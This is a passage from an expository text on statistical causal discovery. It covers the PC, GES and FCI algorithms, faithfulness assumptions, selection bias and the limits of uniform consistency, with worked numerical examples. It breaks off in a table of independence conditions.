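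- If A → B → C and a plain line joins A to C, then A → C. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
- If plain lines join A to B, C and D, and C → B ← D with C and D not joined, then A → B. If B → A held instead, avoiding loops would require C → A and D → A, which would form a new collider at A.

PC as published in 1993 used the first rule and a more general form of the second. Spirtes and colleagues acknowledged that its output could leave a line plain even when only one direction was possible. Meek proved that, with the three rules, every line that stays plain points one way in some member of the class and the other way in another.

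Researchers often know some arrows in advance, and Meek added a fourth rule for that case. In the plain chain, a researcher who knows that X1 causes X2 can apply the first rule twice to get X2 → X3 and X3 → X4. Knowing only that X3 causes X4 doesn't determine the direction of any other line. If the researcher's knowledge contradicts the independences, for example by requiring an arrow between two variables that some set separates, the procedure reports failure.

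### Why the output is correct

Spirtes and colleagues prove that PC's output represents the equivalence class of the true graph if the set of variables is causally sufficient, every unit in the population has the same causal graph, the distribution is faithful to that graph, and every judgement about independence is correct. They admit that real studies often fail to meet these assumptions, but argue that most published statistical models with a causal interpretation need assumptions at least as strong.

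The proof shows that PC never deletes a true line and always deletes a false one. Under faithfulness, two variables joined in the true graph are dependent whichever other variables we hold fixed, so correct judgements of independence never remove their line. If X and Y are not joined, at least one of them, say Y, does not cause the other. The causal Markov condition then makes X and Y independent given Y's parents. Since PC has deleted no true lines, Y's parents are still among Y's current neighbours, so PC will delete the line between X and Y when it tests those parents, if it has not already done so using another set.

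Once the skeleton is right, the recorded separating sets identify the colliders, by the argument used to prove the equivalence theorem, and Meek's rules then give the remaining arrows. The proof assumes causal sufficiency throughout, but a related algorithm, FCI, does not require that assumption.

### How one wrong judgement spreads

The fourth assumption, that every judgement is correct, never holds exactly for finite samples. Suppose the true graph is X4 → X3, X3 → X1 and X3 → X2, so that X3 passes the influence of X4 on to X1 and X2. With strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the correlations are the same as in the pavement example, except that r12 is 0.36 instead of 0. The correct output is three plain lines.

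With 25 observations, the usual 5% test treats any sample correlation below about 0.40 as zero. Suppose that PC therefore wrongly treats X1 and X2 as independent and makes no other mistake. It then has the same independence results as in the pavement example, so it draws X1 → X3 ← X2 and X3 → X4. The skeleton is correct, but all three arrows point the wrong way, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

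The opposite error makes PC miss arrows. If PC wrongly treats X1 and X2 as dependent in the pavement example, it keeps a false line between them. X3 is then no longer an unshielded collider, so all three true arrows become plain lines.

Spirtes and colleagues found that, in practice, PC's skeletons were much more reliable than its arrows. But one mistake in the skeleton can cause others. When PC tests a pair of variables, it holds fixed only their current neighbours. If it wrongly deletes a line early on, it may therefore never hold fixed a variable needed to separate another pair, and a false line survives. SGS avoids this problem because it tries every possible set, but the extra tests give it more chances to delete a true line.

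PC's output can also depend on the order in which the variables appear in the data file, because deleting an edge early changes which tests PC runs later. Colombo and Maathuis (2014), in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning*, propose a version that updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all the tests with a given number of variables held fixed, so the order no longer affects the skeleton.

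Spirtes and colleagues also describe a more drastic failure, in which two large groups of variables are connected by a single line from A to B and every variable is correlated with every other. If one test wrongly indicates that A and B are independent given some third variable, PC deletes the line. The resulting graph implies that everything in one group is independent of everything in the other, which contradicts many correlations in the data. PC does not detect this because it never compares the finished graph with the data as a whole. Spirtes and colleagues suggested repairing such graphs afterwards, and a method that scores whole graphs might be enough for this.

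### Searching by score

Score-based methods assign each graph a number that measures how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and look for the graph with the highest number. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

score = log-likelihood − ½ × ln(n) × number of parameters

Here n is the sample size, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the graph with its best-fitting parameters. Suppose a sample of 1,000 has exactly the correlations of the pavement example. Compared with a graph that has no arrows, the true graph raises the log-likelihood by about 1,147, and the penalty for each arrow is about 3.5. The graph with arrows X4 → X3, X3 → X1 and X3 → X2 has the same number of arrows as the true graph but raises the log-likelihood by only 957, because it implies a correlation of 0.36 between X1 and X2. A complete graph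 fits as well as the true one, but its three superfluous arrows lower its score by about 10 points.

Equivalent graphs have the same BIC score, as Meek points out, so a method can search through equivalence classes instead of individual graphs, as greedy equivalence search (GES) does. According to a University of Pittsburgh description, GES starts with no lines, adds whichever line raises the score most until no addition helps, and then removes lines until no removal helps.

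In the pavement example, GES first joins X3 and X4, which raises the score by 507. It then joins X1 and X3, which adds another 220 (joining X2 and X3 would do equally well). Adding the line between X2 and X3 raises the score by 410 if X3 becomes a collider between X1 and X2, and by 220 if it doesn't, so GES chooses the collider. No further line improves the fit, so adding one would lower the score by 3.5 points. Removing any of the three lines would also lower it. GES therefore finds the same three arrows as PC, although GES starts with no lines and PC starts with all of them.

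Early methods of this kind needed more information from the researcher. Spirtes and colleagues describe one, by Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits, that required the researcher to put the variables in causal order first. Given that order, it analysed data from a simulated medical network in about 15 minutes on a Macintosh II and identified the network's lines very accurately.

Scores have an advantage over PC because a single misleading test cannot disconnect two groups of variables if many other correlations connect them. But they still depend on the assumptions about causes. As the sample grows, a score like BIC favours the graph with the fewest parameters among those that can produce the distribution. This is essentially the simplicity rule discussed earlier, so it can succeed where faithfulness fails, as in the birth control example with all four variables measured, but it also shares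 that rule's failures.

In the smoking example, the wrong graph has one arrow fewer than the true one, and its BIC score is better by about 3.5 points with 1,000 observations. With a million, the difference is about 6.9, so more data make the mistake look better supported. An unmeasured common cause also makes scores misleading, because adding an arrow is often the way to account for the resulting correlation with the smallest penalty.

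A greedy search doesn't compare all graphs, so it could stop at one that isn't the best. David Chickering proved in 2002 that greedy equivalence search (GES) reaches the right equivalence class as the sample grows, but his proof assumes that the distribution is faithful to some graph over the measured variables.

With normal variables, the score depends on the data only through their variances and correlations. Kugler and colleagues use this to reinterpret FLOP, a recent BIC-based method introduced for linear systems with normal noise. They argue that covariance-faithfulness alone would justify using it for many nonlinear systems too. This extends the method to more cases but replaces one untestable assumption with another.

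### What the search costs

Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, too many to score one by one. Testing independences avoids listing the graphs, but the number of tests can also become very large. To keep a true line, SGS has to check every subset of the remaining variables. With 20 variables, that is 262,144 tests per line, or nearly eight million for a graph with 30 lines.

Independence tests with large conditioning sets are also statistically unworkable. With 37 variables that each take three values, testing whether two are independent given all the others means comparing frequencies within 3³⁵ (about 5 × 10¹⁶) combinations of values, almost all of which would be empty in any real sample. Verma and Pearl proposed a shortcut that begins with such tests. It joins each pair of variables that are dependent given all the others, then looks for separating sets only within the tightly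 connected groups that result.

PC starts with small sets instead, and draws them only from current neighbours. If no variable has more than three neighbours in the true graph, 20 variables require at most 440,800 tests, and Spirtes and colleagues say the typical number is much smaller. With up to six neighbours, the limit rises to about 16.6 million. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how dense the true graph is. Sparse graphs with a hundred variables were feasible in 1993, but dense ones remain impractical, as Averin and colleagues confirm.

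This saving depends on faithfulness. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman 2012, first presented in 2003) shows that without this assumption, finding the simplest graph that can produce a given distribution is NP-hard. This is true even if the method knows the distribution exactly, so that there is no sampling error, and has an oracle that instantly answers any question about conditional independence. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The problem remains NP-hard when each variable is limited to three parents.

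Their proof translates a puzzle known to be hard into a causal discovery problem. The puzzle is to decide whether deleting at most k arrows from a network of one-way arrows would break every loop. For each arrow in the puzzle, they create a small cluster of variables that a causal graph can connect in two ways, one of which takes two more parameters than the other. Since a causal graph cannot contain loops, at least one cluster on every loop of the puzzle must use the connection with more parameters. A causal graph with few enough parameters therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could quickly find the simplest graph could quickly solve the puzzle.

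Each cluster also contains a hidden variable, so no graph over the measured variables alone is faithful to the distribution. If one were faithful, and the researcher knew a fixed limit on the number of parents per variable, the SGS algorithm could find the best graph with a number of tests that grows polynomially with the number of variables. Chickering and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to hold in most real applications.

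## What can be learned when common causes are unmeasured?

PC's guarantee requires causal sufficiency, which researchers can rarely be sure of in an observational study. A study of training courses and wages might record attendance, earnings and home addresses, but probably not motivation, and the researchers wouldn't know what else they had missed. Spirtes notes that without causal sufficiency, the equivalence class includes graphs with any number of hidden variables, as long as they imply the same independences among the measured ones. Surprisingly, independences can still sometimes establish that one variable causes another.

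### Two variables

In an example from *Causal Inference*, X is the income of a person's parents during that person's childhood, and Y is the person's income at age 50. Let U stand for everything that might influence both. Given the time order, only three arrows are possible: U → X, U → Y and X → Y. Each is either present or absent, which gives the eight graphs that Robins and colleagues consider.

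In five of these graphs X and Y are dependent. Four contain X → Y, and the fifth is the fork X ← U → Y. So if the two incomes are dependent, the data can't show whether one affects the other, and the right output is "no conclusion". Robins and colleagues point out that these procedures rely on this answer, which most familiar statistical procedures never give.

In the remaining three graphs X and Y are independent, because there are no arrows or only one, out of U. None contains X → Y, so if the incomes turned out to be independent, a researcher who assumes faithfulness would conclude that parents' income has no effect on their children's. The assumption is needed because the complete graph can also make X and Y independent by cancellation, as in the example of wealth, smoking and disease. With faithfulness, a researcher who has data on only two variables and knows their time order can establish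 that an effect is absent, but not that it is present.

### How a third variable can reveal a cause

Robins and colleagues also work through a case with three measured variables in a known time order. For example, let X be how near people live to a training centre, Y whether they attend a course there (treated as a score), and Z their wages some years later. Two unmeasured variables may act as common causes. Motivation may affect both attendance and wages, and the wealth of the neighbourhood may affect both nearness and wages.

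Suppose that nearness and attendance correlate at 0.6, attendance and wages at 0.5, and nearness and wages at 0.3 (the numbers are invented, and the variables are normal with variance 1). Every pair is dependent, but the partial correlation of nearness and wages given attendance is zero, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other two pairs remain dependent when the third variable is held fixed. Under faithfulness, this is enough to show that attendance raises wages:

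1. Nearness has no direct effect on wages. If it had one, the two would be dependent whatever we held fixed.
2. The neighbourhood does not affect both nearness and wages. If it did, it would connect them by a path that holding attendance fixed does not block.
3. Motivation does not affect both attendance and wages. Nearness came before attendance, so their dependence must come from an arrow into attendance, either from nearness or from a hidden cause of both. If motivation also had an arrow into attendance, attendance would be a collider, and holding it fixed would connect nearness to motivation and so to wages. Among the people who attended, those who had travelled furthest would tend to be the most motivated, and would earn more for that reason.
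4. Attendance and wages are dependent, and the only explanation left is that attendance affects wages.

Since nothing else connects attendance and wages, their correlation also gives the size of the effect, 0.5. The argument would still work if a hidden variable affected both nearness and attendance.

Steps 1 to 3 use faithfulness, because each of them infers from an independence that some path is missing. Step 4 needs only the causal Markov condition. To see what could go wrong without faithfulness, suppose that the course is useless, and that the truth is

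attendance = 0.6 × nearness + 0.4 × motivation + noise

wages = 0.3 × nearness + 0.8 × motivation + noise

Perhaps the centre is in a district with better jobs, so that living nearby raises wages directly. Nearness and wages then correlate at 0.3, and attendance and wages at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. These are the same correlations as above, so a researcher relying on them would recommend a course that has no effect on wages. Given the other coefficients, the correlations match only if the direct effect of nearness is exactly 0.3.

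The weaker versions of faithfulness must be extended before they can support this inference. *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) considers a graph like nearness → attendance → wages with a hidden common cause of the last two variables. Adjacency-faithfulness cannot exclude this graph, because it only constrains variables joined by an arrow, and nearness and wages are not. Full faithfulness does exclude it, since the graph implies that no measured variable separates the two. The paper therefore extends adjacency-faithfulness to all pairs that the graph makes inseparable, including those not joined by an arrow. The extended rule is still weaker than faithfulness, but it excludes the same graphs whenever faithfulness holds.

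### Potential causes, genuine causes and spurious associations

Pearl gives general criteria for this kind of reasoning, which don't require a time order. They refer to contexts, meaning any choice of other measured variables to hold fixed, including none. As the blog post *Pearls of Causality #9* (2021) restates them, with X and Y dependent in every context:

- X is a potential cause of Y if, in some context, a third variable Z is dependent on Y but independent of X. If Y caused X, the dependence between Z and Y would carry over to X, so either X causes Y or they have a hidden common cause, or both.
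- X is a genuine cause of Y if some potential cause Z of X is dependent on Y in some context, but becomes independent of Y when we also hold X fixed. Z plays the part that nearness played above. A chain of genuine causes also makes its first member a genuine cause of its last.
- X and Y are spuriously associated if one variable is dependent on X but independent of Y in some context, and another is dependent on Y but independent of X in some context. Neither X nor Y can then cause the other, which leaves a hidden common cause.

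The example of the rain, the broken pipe, the pavement and the falls satisfies two of these criteria. The pipe is dependent on the wetness of the pavement but independent of the rain, so rain is a potential cause of wet pavements. Rain predicts falls, but not once we know whether the pavement is wet, so wet pavements are a genuine cause of falls. PC's arrow from the pavement to the falls is therefore still justified without causal sufficiency, but its other two arrows are not. Frost might both burst pipes and wet the pavement, for example, in which case repairing the pipes would make less difference than the correlation suggests, or none.

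As an example of a spurious association, suppose that nobody has measured smoking, which yellows the fingers and causes lung cancer. Working with dye also yellows the fingers, and asbestos also causes cancer. If these two exposures are unrelated to each other and to smoking, dye is dependent on yellow fingers but not on cancer, while asbestos is dependent on cancer but not on yellow fingers. Yellow fingers and cancer are therefore spuriously associated, and a researcher can discover this without having thought of smoking. From the same data, PC would infer colliders at both yellow fingers and cancer. It would then put arrowheads at both ends of the line between them, which has no meaning in a graph without hidden causes.

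Time order makes all three criteria easier to meet. If X comes before Y and they are dependent in every context, X is a potential cause without a third variable. If the cancer is known to come after the yellow fingers, the dye alone would show that yellow fingers do not cause it. X is a genuine cause of Y if Z and the context variables come before X, X comes before Y, and holding X fixed removes the dependence between Z and Y.

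If two variables don't meet these criteria, that is not evidence against one causing the other. In the earlier example of exercise, mood and sleep, no pair meets any of the criteria, whichever of the three graphs is true.

### FCI and its output

The best-known algorithm for this setting is FCI (fast causal inference), which *Online Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) describes as a modified PC that allows any number of hidden variables. Because that number has no limit, FCI cannot list every graph with hidden variables. It instead uses maximal ancestral graphs, which contain only the measured variables and record which of them cause which, directly or indirectly. Many such graphs usually fit the same independences, so FCI, like PC, returns an equivalence class, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains. A partial ancestral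 graph (PAG) represents this class.

Each end of a line in a PAG carries one of three marks. An arrowhead at a variable means it does not cause the variable at the other end. A tail (no arrowhead) means it does. A circle means the independences don't determine which is true, because some members of the class have an arrowhead there and others have a tail. If there is no selection bias, the combinations have the following meanings.

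| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A causes B, or they have a hidden common cause, or both |
| A o–o B | any of these, or B causes A |

Two variables joined by an arrow A → B may also share a hidden common cause. The pattern around the arrow can sometimes exclude one, as it did for attendance and wages in the nearness example. A line between two variables means that no set of measured variables separates them, not that one directly affects the other.

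FCI begins by joining every pair with a line that has a circle at each end. It then deletes lines and finds unshielded colliders much as PC does. On the pavement data, it deletes the same three lines as PC and finds the collider at the pavement, but it draws only the arrowheads that the collider requires:

rain o→ pavement ←o pipe

As in PC, the pavement can't be a collider between the rain and the falls, so FCI draws pavement → falls. It leaves the circles at the rain and the pipe.

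FCI needs an extra stage for larger graphs. When PC tests two variables, it holds fixed only their neighbours, but with hidden causes, the variables needed to separate a pair may be neighbours of neither. According to *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017), FCI therefore computes a wider set for each variable, called Possible-D-SEP. It tests pairs again while holding fixed subsets of these sets, deletes the line between any pair they separate, and then applies a longer list of orientation rules than PC's.

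The extra tests can make FCI's running time grow exponentially with the number of variables, even if the true graph is sparse. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) introduced a faster version, RFCI, because FCI was infeasible for large graphs. RFCI skips the Possible-D-SEP tests. Its causal conclusions remain correct in the limit of infinite data, but they are slightly less informative. *Causal Structural Learning Via Local Graphs* (2021) points out that variables with very many neighbours also cause difficulty for methods that search neighbourhoods, including PC, because the number of tests and the sample size they require grow with the size of the largest separating set.

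FCI's output is often disappointing. In the earlier example of the lottery, the training course and wages, no pair of variables is separable, so FCI returns three lines with circles at both ends, even though the lottery affects attendance and attendance affects wages.

Exercise, mood and sleep give a PAG with two lines and four circles. Since mood separates the other two, it must cause at least one of them, but the PAG can't show which. Under causal sufficiency, the effect of raising mood on sleep was either 0.5 or zero. Without that assumption, it could take many other values, because if mood affects exercise, a hidden common cause of mood and sleep can account for any part of their correlation. If the researcher knows that exercise came first, the case is the same as that of nearness, attendance and wages, and the effect of mood on sleep must be 0.5.

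The effect of an intervention can be predicted from a PAG only if all the graphs in the class imply the same effect. Spirtes describes an algorithm that returns either that shared effect or "don't know". The algorithm is correct but incomplete. It always returns "don't know" when the graphs imply different effects, but it sometimes does so even when they all imply the same one.

### Selection bias

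So far we have assumed that the sample is representative of the population. If it isn't, two variables can be dependent in the sample even if neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 100 have kidney stones and 100 have pneumonia. The conditions are independent, so 10 people have both, 90 have only stones, 90 have only pneumonia and 810 have neither. A hospital admits everybody with either condition, and 81 of the other 810 people for unrelated reasons. Among its 271 patients, 10 of the 100 with kidney stones (10%) have pneumonia, compared with 90 of the 171 without them (53%), so kidney stones appear to protect people against pneumonia.

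Perduca's (2022) *Some insights about observational biases and causal modeling* uses this effect, known as Berkson's paradox, as its example of selection bias. In the causal graph, admission to hospital is a collider, stones → admission ← pneumonia. The researcher has held admission fixed by working with hospital records. No analysis of those records alone can undo this, because they include only people who were admitted. The same bias can arise in data on survey volunteers or on companies that have stayed in business.

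FCI can also allow for selection bias. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, a 1995 paper by Spirtes, Meek and Thomas Richardson that appeared online in 2013, shows that researchers can use the same algorithm if they interpret its output more cautiously. A tail at A on a line to B then means that A causes B or that A influences who enters the sample. The output is generally less informative than if the researcher knew there was no selection bias, but it can still sometimes show that one variable does or does not cause another.

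### "No confounding variables in the Universe"

Larry Wasserman, a co-author of the paper by Robins and colleagues, criticizes such inferences in his lecture notes, *Causal Inference*. He considers three variables, X, Y and Z, ordered in time, where X and Z are independent given Y. He writes that a researcher following the logic of causal discovery would conclude that X causes Y, that Y causes Z, and that "there are no confounding variables in the Universe". (A confounding variable is a common cause of the two variables being studied.) He calls this last conclusion astounding and takes it as a hint that something is wrong.

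He also argues, more generally, that causal discovery is impossible because we must always allow for unmeasured common causes, the effect of X on Y depends on them, and nobody can estimate a quantity that depends on unobserved variables.

Robins and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from the three-variable case than the one Wasserman describes. They infer that Y causes Z, but not that X causes Y. They rule out variables that affect both attendance and wages, or both nearness and wages, but not the many variables that affect only one of them. Motivation may still affect who attends, as long as it affects wages only through attendance.

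The absence of these common causes follows from faithfulness and an independence that the data could have contradicted, so it is not a separate assumption. If motivation affected both attendance and wages, nearness and wages would be dependent given attendance, unless something cancelled the dependence. In most cases they would be dependent, and the procedure would return no conclusion. Wasserman's general argument fails in the few cases where the procedure gives an answer, because all the faithful models that fit the distribution then agree about the effect, whatever the hidden variables are.

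Still, it is hard to believe that motivation has no effect on wages except through the course. Suppose that it raises attendance and wages by only 0.1 each, that the course has an effect of 0.5, and that nearness affects wages only through attendance. The partial correlation of nearness and wages given attendance is then about −0.009, and we would need about 50,000 people to have an even chance of detecting it. From a smaller study we would probably conclude, wrongly, that there was no common cause, but we would estimate the course's effect as 0.51 instead of 0.50, a small error. The assumption of no confounding variables is therefore more credible if it means only that none is large enough to matter.

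That reading is safe only if nothing else hides the common cause. In the example of the useless course, if the direct effect of nearness on wages is 0.35 instead of 0.3, the cancellation is no longer exact, so faithfulness holds. But the partial correlation is about 0.05, and a test on 1,000 people would miss it about two times in three. When that happens, the researcher would report that attendance raises wages by 0.53, although the true effect is zero.

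## Can a large enough sample guarantee the right graph?

No sample size is large enough to give the right answer for every near-cancellation. In the example of the useless training course, a test on 1,000 people would usually miss a partial correlation of 0.05, but a test on 10,000 people would almost always detect it. Under faithfulness, enough data eventually give the right answer in each such case, but researchers don't know which case they are in, so they can't tell how much data they need.

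### Two kinds of guarantee

Robins and colleagues study procedures that give one of three answers about whether X affects Y: "effect", "no effect" or "no conclusion", which never counts as wrong. Such a procedure is pointwise consistent if, whichever model is true, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the highest probability of a wrong answer across all models goes to zero. No finite sample can reveal an arbitrarily small effect, so under the uniform definition, missing an effect smaller than a chosen margin doesn't count as wrong, but the highest probability must go to zero for every margin, however small.

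For any given model, a pointwise consistent procedure rarely errs once the sample is large enough. But the required size differs between models and may have no upper limit, in which case no single sample size makes errors rare in every model. A researcher would then have to know the true model already to know how much data is enough.

Tests of ordinary correlations can provide the stronger guarantee. With about 5,200 observations, a standard 5% test detects any correlation of 0.05 or more at least 95% of the time. Under their usual assumptions, PC and FCI have only the weaker guarantee, pointwise consistency. Kugler and colleagues consider this a poor standard for designing algorithms, because it is relatively easy to achieve and doesn't prevent bad results in finite samples.

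### A cancellation for every sample size

In the earlier smoking example, the influence of wealth exactly cancels an effect of 0.72. If the effect is 0.74 instead, the correlation between smoking and disease is 0.02. The model is then faithful, so assuming faithfulness does not rule it out.

With 10,000 observations, the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.02 is two standard errors from zero. A 5% test will miss it about half the time. A researcher who hasn't measured wealth will then report that smoking has no effect on disease, although its effect is large. More data would help with this model, but there is always another model with an equally large effect and a closer cancellation.

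| Effect of smoking | Correlation with disease | Observations that bring it to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| 0.722 | 0.002 | 1 million |
| 0.7202 | 0.0002 | 100 million |

Even with enough data, the researcher doesn't learn that smoking is harmful, because a correlation between two variables that may have a hidden common cause justifies only the answer "no conclusion". The extra data replace a wrong answer with that inconclusive one.

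Robins and colleagues turn this example into a proof that no uniformly consistent procedure exists for two variables with a known time order and a possible hidden common cause. They leave aside procedures that never settle on a definite answer in any model. Suppose a procedure settles on "no effect" in some model where X and Y are independent. For any sample size, we can choose a faithful model with a sizeable effect in which X and Y are so nearly independent that every possible outcome of the sampling has almost the same probability in both models. The procedure's answer depends only on the sample, so it must be "no effect" almost as often in the second model, where it is wrong. We can do this at every sample size, so the highest probability of error never approaches zero.

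A procedure that settles on "effect" in some model also fails, because, as we saw, a hidden cause with four states can reproduce any distribution of two yes-or-no variables without either affecting the other.

The near-cancelled effect can be of any size. For linear models with normal noise, Robins and colleagues prove that, given any causal effect and any correlation, some faithful model has that effect and a correlation as close as desired to the given one. For example, an increase of one unit in X might raise Y by 5 units, while a hidden cause that correlates with X at −0.99 has a coefficient of 5.05 on Y. The correlation between X and Y is then 5 − 0.99 × 5.05, or about 0.0005. Such a system would be bizarre, but the assumptions allow it.

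The same problem makes confidence intervals uninformative. A 95% interval for the effect of X on Y should contain the true effect at least 95% of the time in every model. Wasserman points out in *Causal Inference* that only the whole number line meets this requirement, however large the sample, because models with effects of every size produce nearly the same data.

### Extra variables, unknown directions and experiments

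Measuring more variables doesn't remove the problem. Take three variables in a known time order, like nearness, attendance and wages. If we assume faithfulness, an independence among them can show that one causes another. There is a pointwise consistent test for this but no uniformly consistent one, because a near-cancellation can imitate that independence, as in the example of the useless course. Robins and colleagues extend this result to any set of measured variables in linear models with normal noise, as long as there may also be hidden variables.

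Hidden causes aren't necessary either. If the researcher has measured every common cause but doesn't know the direction of the arrows, a near-cancellation can reverse them. In the pavement example, PC correctly inferred that wet pavements cause falls. Consider a rival graph in which rain and the leaking pipe cause falls directly, and rain, the pipe and falls all make the pavement wet:

falls = 0.48 × rain + 0.48 × pipe + noise

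wetness = 0.40 × rain + 0.40 × pipe + 0.42 × falls + noise

With suitable amounts of noise, these equations reproduce all six correlations of the original example (the coefficients in the second equation are rounded). The match depends on an exact coincidence, which faithfulness excludes. But if the effect of rain on falls is 0.50 instead of 0.48, the partial correlation of rain and falls given the pavement is about 0.02 instead of zero, and the rival is faithful. With 1,000 observations, PC would usually treat this partial correlation as zero and draw an arrow from the pavement to falls, although the true arrow runs the other way.

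Robins and colleagues prove that, for these four variables, there is no uniformly consistent test of whether the effect of the third on the fourth has a given nonzero value. Zero is special when there are only two variables and no hidden causes, because only a lack of effect can then explain a lack of correlation. In that case, a test of correlation is also a test of whether there is an effect.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem because it removes the arrows into X. The difference between the treated and untreated groups then equals the causal effect, and we can estimate such differences with a uniform guarantee. If smoking were assigned at random in the model where the effect is 0.74, it would correlate with disease at about 0.51, since wealth would no longer mask the effect. We would detect this correlation more than four times in five with a trial of 30 people, whereas with 10,000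 observations and no experiment we would miss the correlation of 0.02 half the time.

Measuring the common cause also helps, but isn't always enough. Robins and colleagues show that uniformly consistent tests exist if the measured common cause takes a fixed, finite number of values. If it is continuous, or has so many values that few people share one, no such test exists unless we also assume something about how smoothly the probabilities change with its value. Even a researcher who could measure everything that happened before X and Y would need this assumption.

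### How probable is a close cancellation?

A worst-case guarantee gives a model with a nearly perfect cancellation the same weight as any other model, but Bayesian statistics weighs models by how probable they are. In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge* (1999), Robins and Wasserman asked whether this weighting justifies inferring "no effect" from "no correlation".

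A large enough sample can guarantee the right graph if the researcher gives each graph a fixed probability in advance and spreads it smoothly over that graph's parameters. As the sample grows, effects must cancel more closely to go undetected, and the probability of so close a cancellation shrinks towards zero. If X and Y are independent, the researcher becomes more and more certain that X does not affect Y.

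However, this depends on how probable it was in advance that X and Y have no common cause. As a rough calculation, suppose that 10,000 observations give a sample correlation of almost exactly zero. Either nothing connects X and Y, or they have a common cause, with or without an effect of X on Y. Suppose also that if they have a common cause, every correlation between −1 and 1 was equally likely. The result is then about 80 times more probable if nothing connects X and Y than if they have a common cause.

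If the two explanations were initially equally probable, the odds are now 80 to 1 that nothing connects the variables. But a social scientist might think there was only one chance in 1,000 that two variables of interest have no common cause. For that person, a common cause is still about 12 times more probable than no connection, and the near-zero correlation could easily reflect an effect that the common cause hides. A million observations would raise the factor from 80 to 800, which would make the two explanations roughly equally probable for that person.

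The result therefore depends on whether the probability that X and Y have no common cause is small relative to the sample size. Robins and Wasserman model this by letting the probability shrink as the sample grows, though they don't mean that anybody's beliefs change in this way. If it shrinks fast enough, the odds that X affects Y never settle in either direction, even under faithfulness. They argue that such a small probability matches what professionals in epidemiology, economics and the social sciences believe, because the world contains so many potential common causes that it would be surprising if none affected both X and Y. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small causal effects, and that even fairly large correlations don't justify causal conclusions without knowledge of the subject.

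Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson replied in the same year. In 2003, Spirtes and Scheines, writing with Robins and Wasserman, presented both results and left the choice between them open. Under any fixed, smooth prior that gives the true graph some probability, the procedures converge to the truth, but which prior is reasonable depends on the subject.

The two camps agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often real-world variables have no common cause. Answering that question takes experience with similar systems, so it is hard to claim that the procedures need no background knowledge. The critics' argument is strong for variables such as income and health, which thousands of things affect, and weaker for a small engineered system whose few inputs are all recorded.

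Both calculations treat common causes as either absent or possibly large. Many researchers would say that a common cause surely exists but is probably weak. In the linear smoking model, the effect is the correlation minus ac, where a and c are the influences of the common cause on smoking and on disease. If neither influence can exceed 0.3 in size, a correlation of 0.02 implies an effect between −0.07 and 0.11, apart from sampling error. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because its width comes entirely from the assumed limit of 0.3. This is called sensitivity analysis. Robins and colleagues list it among the options for observational studies, along with measuring as many common causes as possible and continuing to use search procedures with weaker guarantees. They describe all three as controversial.

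Wasserman goes much further and calls causal discovery impossible. He describes the reliance on pointwise guarantees as "Panglossian asymptotics", after Voltaire's Pangloss, who believes that all is for the best. The theorems don't support quite so strong a conclusion, because they rule out a guarantee that covers every faithful model at once but don't show that a procedure usually errs. Robins and colleagues also point out that the same objection applies to stepwise regression and every other method that drops variables because their estimated effects are small. By Wasserman's standard, much of everyday statistical practice would be impossible too.

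### Assuming a margin

The obvious way to deal with models near a cancellation is to assume that the true model isn't one of them. Zhang and Spirtes call this assumption strong faithfulness in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012, first published in 2003). For normal variables, it requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed a fixed threshold λ in absolute value. Ordinary faithfulness is the special case where λ is zero.

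Under strong faithfulness, and with all common causes measured, uniform consistency is possible again. Every partial correlation is either exactly zero or larger than λ, so we can set the cut-off halfway between. If λ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05, which with 10,000 observations is five standard errors from both zero and λ. Ten variables have 11,520 partial correlations, but the chance that any of them has an estimate on the wrong side of the cut-off is below 1%, whichever model is true. Keeping the chance of error that low takes about a million observations if λ is 0.01, and 100 million if λ is 0.001.

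Kalisch and Bühlmann proved a version for PC in which the number of variables can grow as any power of the sample size, provided that each variable has few enough neighbours. Their threshold for the size of nonzero partial correlations can shrink as the sample grows. Apart from constants, it is the square root of (largest number of neighbours × logarithm of the number of variables ÷ sample size). For 1,000 variables with at most five neighbours each and 1,000 observations, this is about 0.19, so the guarantee applies to a study of that size only if every nonzero partial correlation is fairly large.

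Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, explain that PC essentially needs a restricted version of this condition to find the right equivalence class reliably. The restricted version covers only the pairs of variables and the conditioning sets relevant to PC. It is therefore important how many models satisfy it.

### The volume near the surfaces

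The measure-zero argument for faithfulness relies on the fact that a surface has no volume. But if we exclude everything within some distance of the surface, we exclude a slab, which does have volume. Wasserman compares the set of unfaithful models to a spider web, small in a sense but very complex.

Uhler and colleagues show what the web looks like for three normal variables with an arrow between each pair:

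X₁ = noise

X₂ = aX₁ + noise

X₃ = bX₁ + cX₂ + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1, and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so the possible models fill a cube. The three pairs of variables have six correlations, three with nothing held fixed and three with the remaining variable held fixed. Each of the six is zero on a different surface in the cube:

| Independence | Where it holds |
|---|---|
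| X₁ and X₂ | a = 0 |
| X₁ and X₃ given X₂ | b = 0 |
| X₂ and X₃ given X₁ | c = 0 |
| X₁ and X₃ | b + ac = 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ given X₃ | bc − a = 0 |
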